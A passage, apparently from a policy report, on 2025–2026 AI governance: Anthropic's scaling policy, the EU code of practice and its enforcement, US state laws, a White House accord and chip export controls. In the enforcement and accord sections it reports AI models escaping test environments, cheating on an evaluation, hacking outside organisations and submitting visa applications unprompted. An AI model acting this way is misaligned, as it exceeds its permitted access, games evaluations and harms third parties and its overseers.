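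Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the market open after the announcement. Investors may have thought the reassurance was worth a six-week delay, although rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had also circulated that weekend. Either way, the delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic financially. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it, and he did not present it as a requirement of the policy. The delay is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders will slow down when they choose to, but weak evidence that a written framework can make them do so. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they are allowed to use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, though Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

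Frameworks may influence other companies more than the ones that write them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because rivals want the same recruits and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies soon take an interest. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but it fits the early history, since two of Anthropic's main rivals published similar frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. Weaker promises could spread the same way. OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

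The frameworks have also influenced the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU. This is the most important evidence that they are more than publicity, because a legislator can turn a voluntary practice into a duty for companies that never adopted it. But the duty may not cover everything the company originally promised. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and has a separate compliance framework for California's law. According to Calvin, that framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company. Anthropic could therefore violate its scaling policy without necessarily breaking the law.

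## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In the European Union, a developer that neglects its own safety framework may have to answer to a regulator. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to manage the risks of their most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework, follow it and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act.

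### The duties and the origin of the code

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). All of these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Developers have four more duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. A model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. In July 2025 that threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

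These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, as the law firm WSGR explains.

The Act leaves open how companies should assess systemic risk and how far they must reduce it. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed detailed binding rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation". The final law adopted a similar approach, allowing companies to help draw up a code. If that effort failed, the Commission could impose common rules, which gave companies good reason to take part.

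Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and developers had their own workshops with the experts. But the experts did not need to reach consensus, unlike the committees that write European standards. They finished on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

### What a signatory gains

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, companies may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until an accepted European standard is available, but only following the standard brings a "presumption of conformity". No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Secondary sources disagree about the legal effect of signing, and a LexisNexis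 guide, for example, wrongly attributes the presumption to the code.

Without the presumption, the Commission can ask a signatory for more evidence, or decide that the company's measures were inadequate in a particular case.

The main advantage of signing the code is lighter supervision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code. Companies that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A company can withdraw its signature at any time but must still comply with the Act.

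| Position | Companies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Almawave, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta | The AI Office mainly checks that they follow the code |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | Must show compliance on transparency and copyright in another way |
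| Signed nothing | Meta and all Chinese developers, among others | Must show compliance with every duty in another way |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. The first list, in August 2025, had 26 companies (Kroet, 2025), but the best-known developers have all stayed. TechInformed reported that Meta called the code too restrictive and said Europe was heading "down the wrong path". xAI objected to "overreach" in the other chapters.

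The refusals matter despite their small number because Meta builds frontier models and Chinese companies publish the best open-weight ones. The Act still applies to these companies if they offer those models in the EU. But fines are probably much harder to collect from a company with little business in Europe, and an order to withdraw an open-weight model would come too late to recall the copies already downloaded.

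### From a risk to a decision

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It turns the Act's general duties into a procedure, which resembles the company frameworks but has more fixed steps and deadlines:

1. The developer writes a framework. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office a copy within five business days of doing so.
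2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must look for others as well, and describe how each could lead to harm.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, studying past incidents and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
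4. It compares the estimate with criteria it has set in advance and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards or tighter security and repeats the assessment from the beginning.
6. It brings in independent evaluators. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.
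7. It reports its assessment to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release. It must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. A serious cybersecurity breach, for instance, has a five-day limit.

Developers must carry out the full assessment before the model goes on the market. They also promise to run lighter tests throughout the model's development and to review the whole framework at least once a year after its release.

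### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Critics attack the code most for the discretion it gives developers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that neither the AI Act nor the code specifies how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. Anthropic's choices about its Mythos model seemed reasonable, but another company's might not be.

Suppose two developers each have a model that, like Mythos Preview, completes the British institute's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. One developer has set its limit at a single success, and the other at success in most attempts. The first must add safeguards, but the second may be able to release its model as it is. Both could be following the code if they had justified their limits in advance.

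CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the advance commitment a safeguard because the developer cannot quietly relax its limit just before a launch. This improves on a purely private policy, but a developer can still revise its framework between models if it records the change and its reasons. The code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which should prevent the worst revisions, although companies largely determine what the state of the art is.

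The code's effect depends heavily on how a signatory defines acceptable risk, as Anthropic's case shows. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but as a signatory it is still supposed to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. It might reconcile the two positions by counting a risk as acceptable when rivals are about to create the same risk anyway.

As critics say, the developer makes the first decision, but the Commission has the legal power to reject its reasoning and order more safeguards. To do that, the AI Office has to know when a developer's account is wrong, and most of what it knows comes from the developer. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three research and advocacy groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims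 about computing power and test results itself.

### The Commission's powers

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the Commission's escalating powers article by article.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Requests in August and October |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint experts to do so, with access to its source code if necessary | None |
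| Measures (Article 93) | Order safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can also hold a structured dialogue with a company before demanding access or ordering measures. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can close the matter and make the commitments binding, so that the company could no longer rewrite them.

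For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the highest possible fine is €300 million, or 3% of turnover. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of their turnover is less than €15 million. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion.

Even large fines may not deter a company that expects to gain a great deal by moving first. If the company with a €10 billion turnover saw a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost would be €30 million, which could be small compared with the value of beating a rival to market. The Commission's strongest sanction is to withdraw the model from the EU market, which would end the company's European sales of it but not its sales elsewhere.

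### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies about their compliance. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission said these "technical compliance dialogues" would still be its first choice after that, and that it would use its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made that approach harder to sustain. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

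Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI also notified the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about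 copyright. A company that ignores such a request receives another, and can then be fined.

In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. By late November, Uuk writes, the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It was also asking about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

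The Commission may next open a formal investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it was preparing cases against both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Either case would face a legal obstacle. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. The code supports the Commission's argument, because signatories recognise that they should assess risks during development as well as after release. But the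 code is voluntary and cannot extend the law, so if the exemption applies, OpenAI and Anthropic may have breached the code without breaking the law.

The early cases also make the advantage of signing less clear. Non-signatories were supposed to face closer scrutiny, yet the two companies that have publicly faced the hardest questions both signed the whole code. The office chose them because of the incidents. Even so, refusing to sign has so far brought Meta little visible disadvantage.

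This is a reasonable pace for a new regulator. Christoph compares it with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened its first case within months but issued no fines in the first year. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI tells Soares (2026) that she expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

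### A small office under pressure

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares. Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, but those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

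The office does have a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. In August, the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The post had been open since late 2024. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be especially valuable because employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports.

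Political pressure may be the harder constraint. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the frontier developers that the AI Office supervises are American, so fining one of them could cost Europe far more in trade than the fine brings in. The US government can impose that cost even though it has no say over EU law.

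### What the AI Omnibus delayed

The AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed much of the Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The changes therefore did little to reduce frontier developers' duties as model makers.

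The code's timing probably helped, because it was ready before the model rules took effect. Nobody could argue for delaying those rules because guidance was missing, as the Commission had done when the European standards were late.

The Omnibus also tightened some rules. It added two prohibited uses of AI, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to those inside very large platforms and search engines. A draft regulation from October 2026 would set procedures for such cases, including a five-year limit on fines that restarts with each of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. These powers are useful, but they give the same small office much more work.

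### Does the code anchor the patchwork?

The code is arguably an anchor in Tanner and colleagues' sense, a text on which others build. METR (2025) published a template for company safety frameworks that "draws primarily" on the code's safety and security chapter, and placed it in the public domain for any developer to use. The code also connects to other parts of the patchwork. Signatories must take account of risks that the international network of safety institutes identifies, if the AI Office endorses the network's work for that purpose, and they may be able to rely on international standards.

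However, much of the borrowing went from companies to the code. Companies had published safety frameworks for nearly two years before the code was finished, and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the code's measures with existing industry practices. California's law on frontier AI, which followed a few months after the code, also requires a published framework and incident reports. This resemblance does not show that California copied Europe, because both could have drawn on the same company policies.

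The code probably has a modest effect on developers that already tested their models and published a framework. It adds deadlines, an unredacted copy for the regulator and a duty to explain changes. It may affect developers that were behind more. xAI, which was late with its framework, agreed to sign the safety and security chapter at the end of July 2025 and finished the framework in August. The timing suggests that European law helped, though xAI had also promised a framework at the Seoul summit and was under pressure to deliver it.

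The code could change how developers act outside Europe without any other government adopting it, if they keep their European safeguards in the models they sell elsewhere. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. It is hard to detect because, when developers act the same way everywhere, there is no difference between markets to compare.

Such an effect would also have limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes fairly stable systems with predictable risks, and that its reliance on companies' discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. The summer's incidents, in which two signatories lost control of agents during tests, fit that concern. They do not show that the code made no difference, because nobody knows how many such incidents would have happened without it.

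The EU is also trying to spread its approach through diplomacy. Uuk notes that Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but the Commission has not won over the Trump administration. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices, and their replies could provide better evidence of the code's influence. So far, only the Commission and the companies have seen the replies.

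## The United States' policy reversal of 2025 and what survived it

The best-known signatories of Europe's code are American companies, but in 2025 the US government turned against much of AI governance. President Donald Trump took office on 20 January and spent the year undoing or redirecting his predecessor's AI policy. The United States had been the patchwork's most powerful supporter, so this reversal is a natural test of whether the patchwork is robust. If it is, the rest should have survived the loss of US support.

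The comparison is imperfect because AI changed at the same time, and because an institution can survive without restraining anyone. By mid-2026, models could hack well enough to alarm any government, so some of the new rules would probably have come under any president.

### What the government withdrew

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. As Just Security notes, Biden's order had required companies to report on their largest training runs and share their safety measures. This was the main federal requirement for frontier developers and applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

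In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the center to focus on demonstrable security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, to act as the industry's main contact in government, and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The government's AI strategy, *Winning the Race* (2025), then assigned the center to test frontier models for national security risks, so testing continued under the new name.

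On 11 December Trump signed an order authorising federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration saw as a hindrance, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The president can revoke a predecessor's order, withhold a signature or rename an agency on his own, but only Congress or the courts can set aside a state law.

### Which parts survived

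| Part | What happened from 2025 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting duties | Ended | They rested on an executive order |
| US safety institute | Continued with a narrower mission, then weakened in 2026 | Developers still agreed to tests, and officials wanted to know about hacking and weapons risks |
| AI summits | Continued, but dropped most of the safety agenda | Host governments wanted investment and access to AI |
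| International AI Safety Report | Continued | The experts did not need American approval |
| UN panel and dialogue | Grew | A large majority in the General Assembly outvoted the United States |
| Other safety institutes | Continued | National budgets, above all Britain's |
| Technical standards | Continued, but late in Europe | Standards bodies have their own members and procedures |
| Company safety frameworks | Grew in number, but some promises weakened | The Seoul deadline, then European and state law |
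| EU AI Act | Grew, though the EU postponed some rules | European law |
| State laws | Grew | State legislatures acted, and Congress did not stop them |
| Chip export controls | Continued, with changes | The federal government wanted to keep them |

Only the federal reporting duties ended outright. Most other parts had their own laws, funding or members, which is roughly the independence Vincent Ostrom required of the centres in a polycentric order.

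But the damage may have spread further than the table suggests. A government can weaken parts of the patchwork that it never touches by leaving careful companies exposed to competition from careless ones. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly for lack of effective regulation, though nobody can know whether a stricter federal policy would have saved that promise.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to fill some of the gap. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Biden's order used the same figure and phrase, so a small piece of the repealed federal policy survived in state law. The threshold is ten times as high as the EU's.

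The heaviest duties fall on large developers, meaning those whose revenue, with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal deployment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses;
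- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. (Smaller frontier developers have this duty too.)

The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law bans materially false statements about such risks and protects safety staff who report violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

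The duty to comply with the framework is the most valuable of these because it turns a company's promise into a legal obligation. But the company still chooses what to promise, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep its strictest promises in a separate document, as Anthropic does.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count without injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. No injuries came to light from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of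 2026, so SB 53 probably did not require either company to report them unless they met the conditions for deception.

Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The maximum under the EU AI Act is 3%.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. She had already agreed with legislators to amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

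The amendments brought the law close to California's. The June version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has much lower fines and no such ban.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
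| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The Department of Financial Services, through a new office |

The New York department can also write detailed rules, so it can respond to new kinds of model without waiting for the legislature. This power may matter more than the differences in the table.

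*America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) noted in July that Illinois had just become the first state to require outside audits of AI models. The Illinois law, SB 315, otherwise resembles the other two and takes effect at the start of 2027. Large frontier developers must undergo the audits every year starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

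None of the three laws lets a regulator stop a release. Just Security pointed out that the California and New York laws require disclosure but no particular safeguards. The Illinois audits will check a developer's claims about itself, but the developer will still decide whether to launch.

Before the reversal, California had considered a stronger law. SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down, and would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, nearly four months before Trump took office, so federal hostility cannot explain why California settled for a disclosure law.

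### Can Washington override the states?

A federal law could pre-empt the state laws, replacing them or making them unenforceable. Congress has had several chances to pass one. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Just Security described as an attempt to pre-empt state regulation of frontier AI while discouraging federal oversight. The framework was still only a proposal in July 2026.

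Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have drafted a Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own plan in June 2026, which Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes as "reverse federalism" because it would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Such a law could end the states' role but keep most of their requirements. A weaker federal law that also blocked the states would be the outcome AI Now warned about.

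SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule or federal guidance on incident reports in place of the state's own requirements, if the federal version is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal version and then breaks it also violates California law. This is a good example of one centre adjusting to another in advance, although few federal requirements of this kind exist yet.

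Supporters of pre-emption say that separate state laws will produce chaos. Bailey, who wants stronger federal institutions, warns of a "fragmented fifty-state patchwork", and the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law another unique state standard. So far the problem looks modest for frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could handle the main difference by reporting everything within 72 hours. The complaint would be stronger if many more states wrote their own audit rules.

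### Federal oversight returns by request

The administration began to change course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers for voluntary tests before release. The testing period was 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

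PPC Land calls this a full circle since the repeal of Biden's order, but that order required companies to report, while participation under Trump's is voluntary. Trump's order also gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. The new order is more ambitious in one respect, because officials who test a model themselves do not have to rely on the developer's account of it.

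Ten days after the order, the government went beyond requests and used its export powers to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models. Bailey complains that weeks later the government had not officially explained what triggered these steps or why it lifted the restrictions. He calls this "vibe policymaking" and wants clear rules on who decides, on what evidence and with what right of appeal.

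### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The text takes up one page, followed by a page of signatures. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they follow human intentions, both in training and in use. It looks for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes sure its models do not break into other systems.
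2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed the accord and circulated the first draft, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed.

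This is almost the reverse of what happened with the EU's code, so the accord covers Meta, a frontier developer that the code did not. Meta's leading part is also a reason for caution, since Downs and colleagues would expect parties to write agreements that they can keep without much sacrifice. The accord is easy to keep because it has no penalties and originally had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that it refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but described the accord as only "a start".

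A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

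On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. The White House listed SpaceX, xAI's owner, in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026).

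All of this remains voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could meet every December deadline before its auditor had examined any models. Still, the accord could bring outside audits to six major companies more than a year before Illinois requires them.

### Resilience or dependence?

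This record can be read as a success for the patchwork. One part disappeared, but three states passed laws, the UN created two new bodies, and by late 2026 the federal government was itself asking for tests and audits. Nobody planned this recovery, but several independent centres responded to the gap another had left, and New York adjusted its law to fit California's.

A less comfortable reading is that states and companies filled only the easy parts of the gap. They mostly supplied disclosure through published frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries. The federal government kept the power to decide what happens to a dangerous model. When it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company withdrew them from all users within a day, which no state regulator could have achieved. The federal government also controls American chip exports and any agreement with China.

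The evidence favours the less comfortable reading in cases where a developer has to give up something valuable. But the reversal removed less than it seems to have, because the patchwork contained few binding limits. Biden's order did not let the government block a release. The events of 2025 therefore show that disclosure rules can survive the loss of federal support, but they are poor evidence about whether stricter limits would.

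Events could soon favor one of the two readings over the other. If a state fined a leading developer against the administration's wishes, and the developer changed its conduct nationwide, the states would have shown that they can do more than collect documents. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker ones, a single federal decision would have undone most of the states' work. A law that followed OpenAI's model would be harder to interpret, because the rules would survive but the federal government would have to enforce them.

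The accord's deadlines provide another test of whether its commitments have support outside the White House. The commitment to hire an auditor has that support if customers, insurers or state officials respond when a signatory has not hired one by January. If only the task force can make the company act, the commitment will last only as long as the administration remains interested in it.

California must also start publishing annual, anonymised reports on critical safety incidents in 2027. A report with few incidents would be hard to interpret because the law defines these incidents so narrowly. If the state learned of a serious incident before the federal government did, that would be much better evidence that the states had built something the federal government lacked.

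## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The federal government kept these export controls through the reversal of 2025, although it changed them several times. They are the only part of the patchwork designed to hold back developers in another country without that country's agreement.

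### Why chips are a point of control

Ideas and files are easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can supply each stage of making them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential tools. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly and comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

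Most of these factories are outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods they make with certain US technology. If a Taiwanese factory uses American tools or software to make a chip above the performance threshold, it needs a US licence to send the chip to China, as if the chip were an American export. Virtually every advanced chip plant depends on American tools, so the rule covers almost every advanced chip.

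The US government still wanted its allies to restrict exports, especially of chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for the most advanced older-generation machines too. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US controls, extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), but exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls.

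Taiwan added Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to its own control list in June 2025. By then, Huawei had already obtained many foreign-made components. TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### One sale, from threshold to penalty

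Take an exporter that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 to a Chinese cloud company. The terms are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. The exporter first works out the chip's "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by bit length, is therefore about 15,800. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some less powerful chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. If the TPP is higher than that, BIS presumes that it will deny the application, which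 rules out Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell chips.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that American customers need. Its total shipments of that chip to China cannot exceed half its shipments within the United States. The application must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its cloud customers, and list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must carry out tests on US soil on a sample from each shipment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that chips from Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, which had just raised tariffs on chips in this performance range.

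None of these conditions concerns AI safety. A Chinese buyer does not have to test its models for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety framework. Several of the certifications exist to protect the supply of chips to American customers.

The controls are weakest after delivery. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress describes smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and stuck them on other machines. Violators the United States can reach face up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines per criminal violation, civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal, and a ban on further exports. In the largest case so far, the Justice Department has charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. But reselling the chips inside China is legal under Chinese law.

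### Four years of rules and reversals

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips that combine high processing power with fast links to other chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
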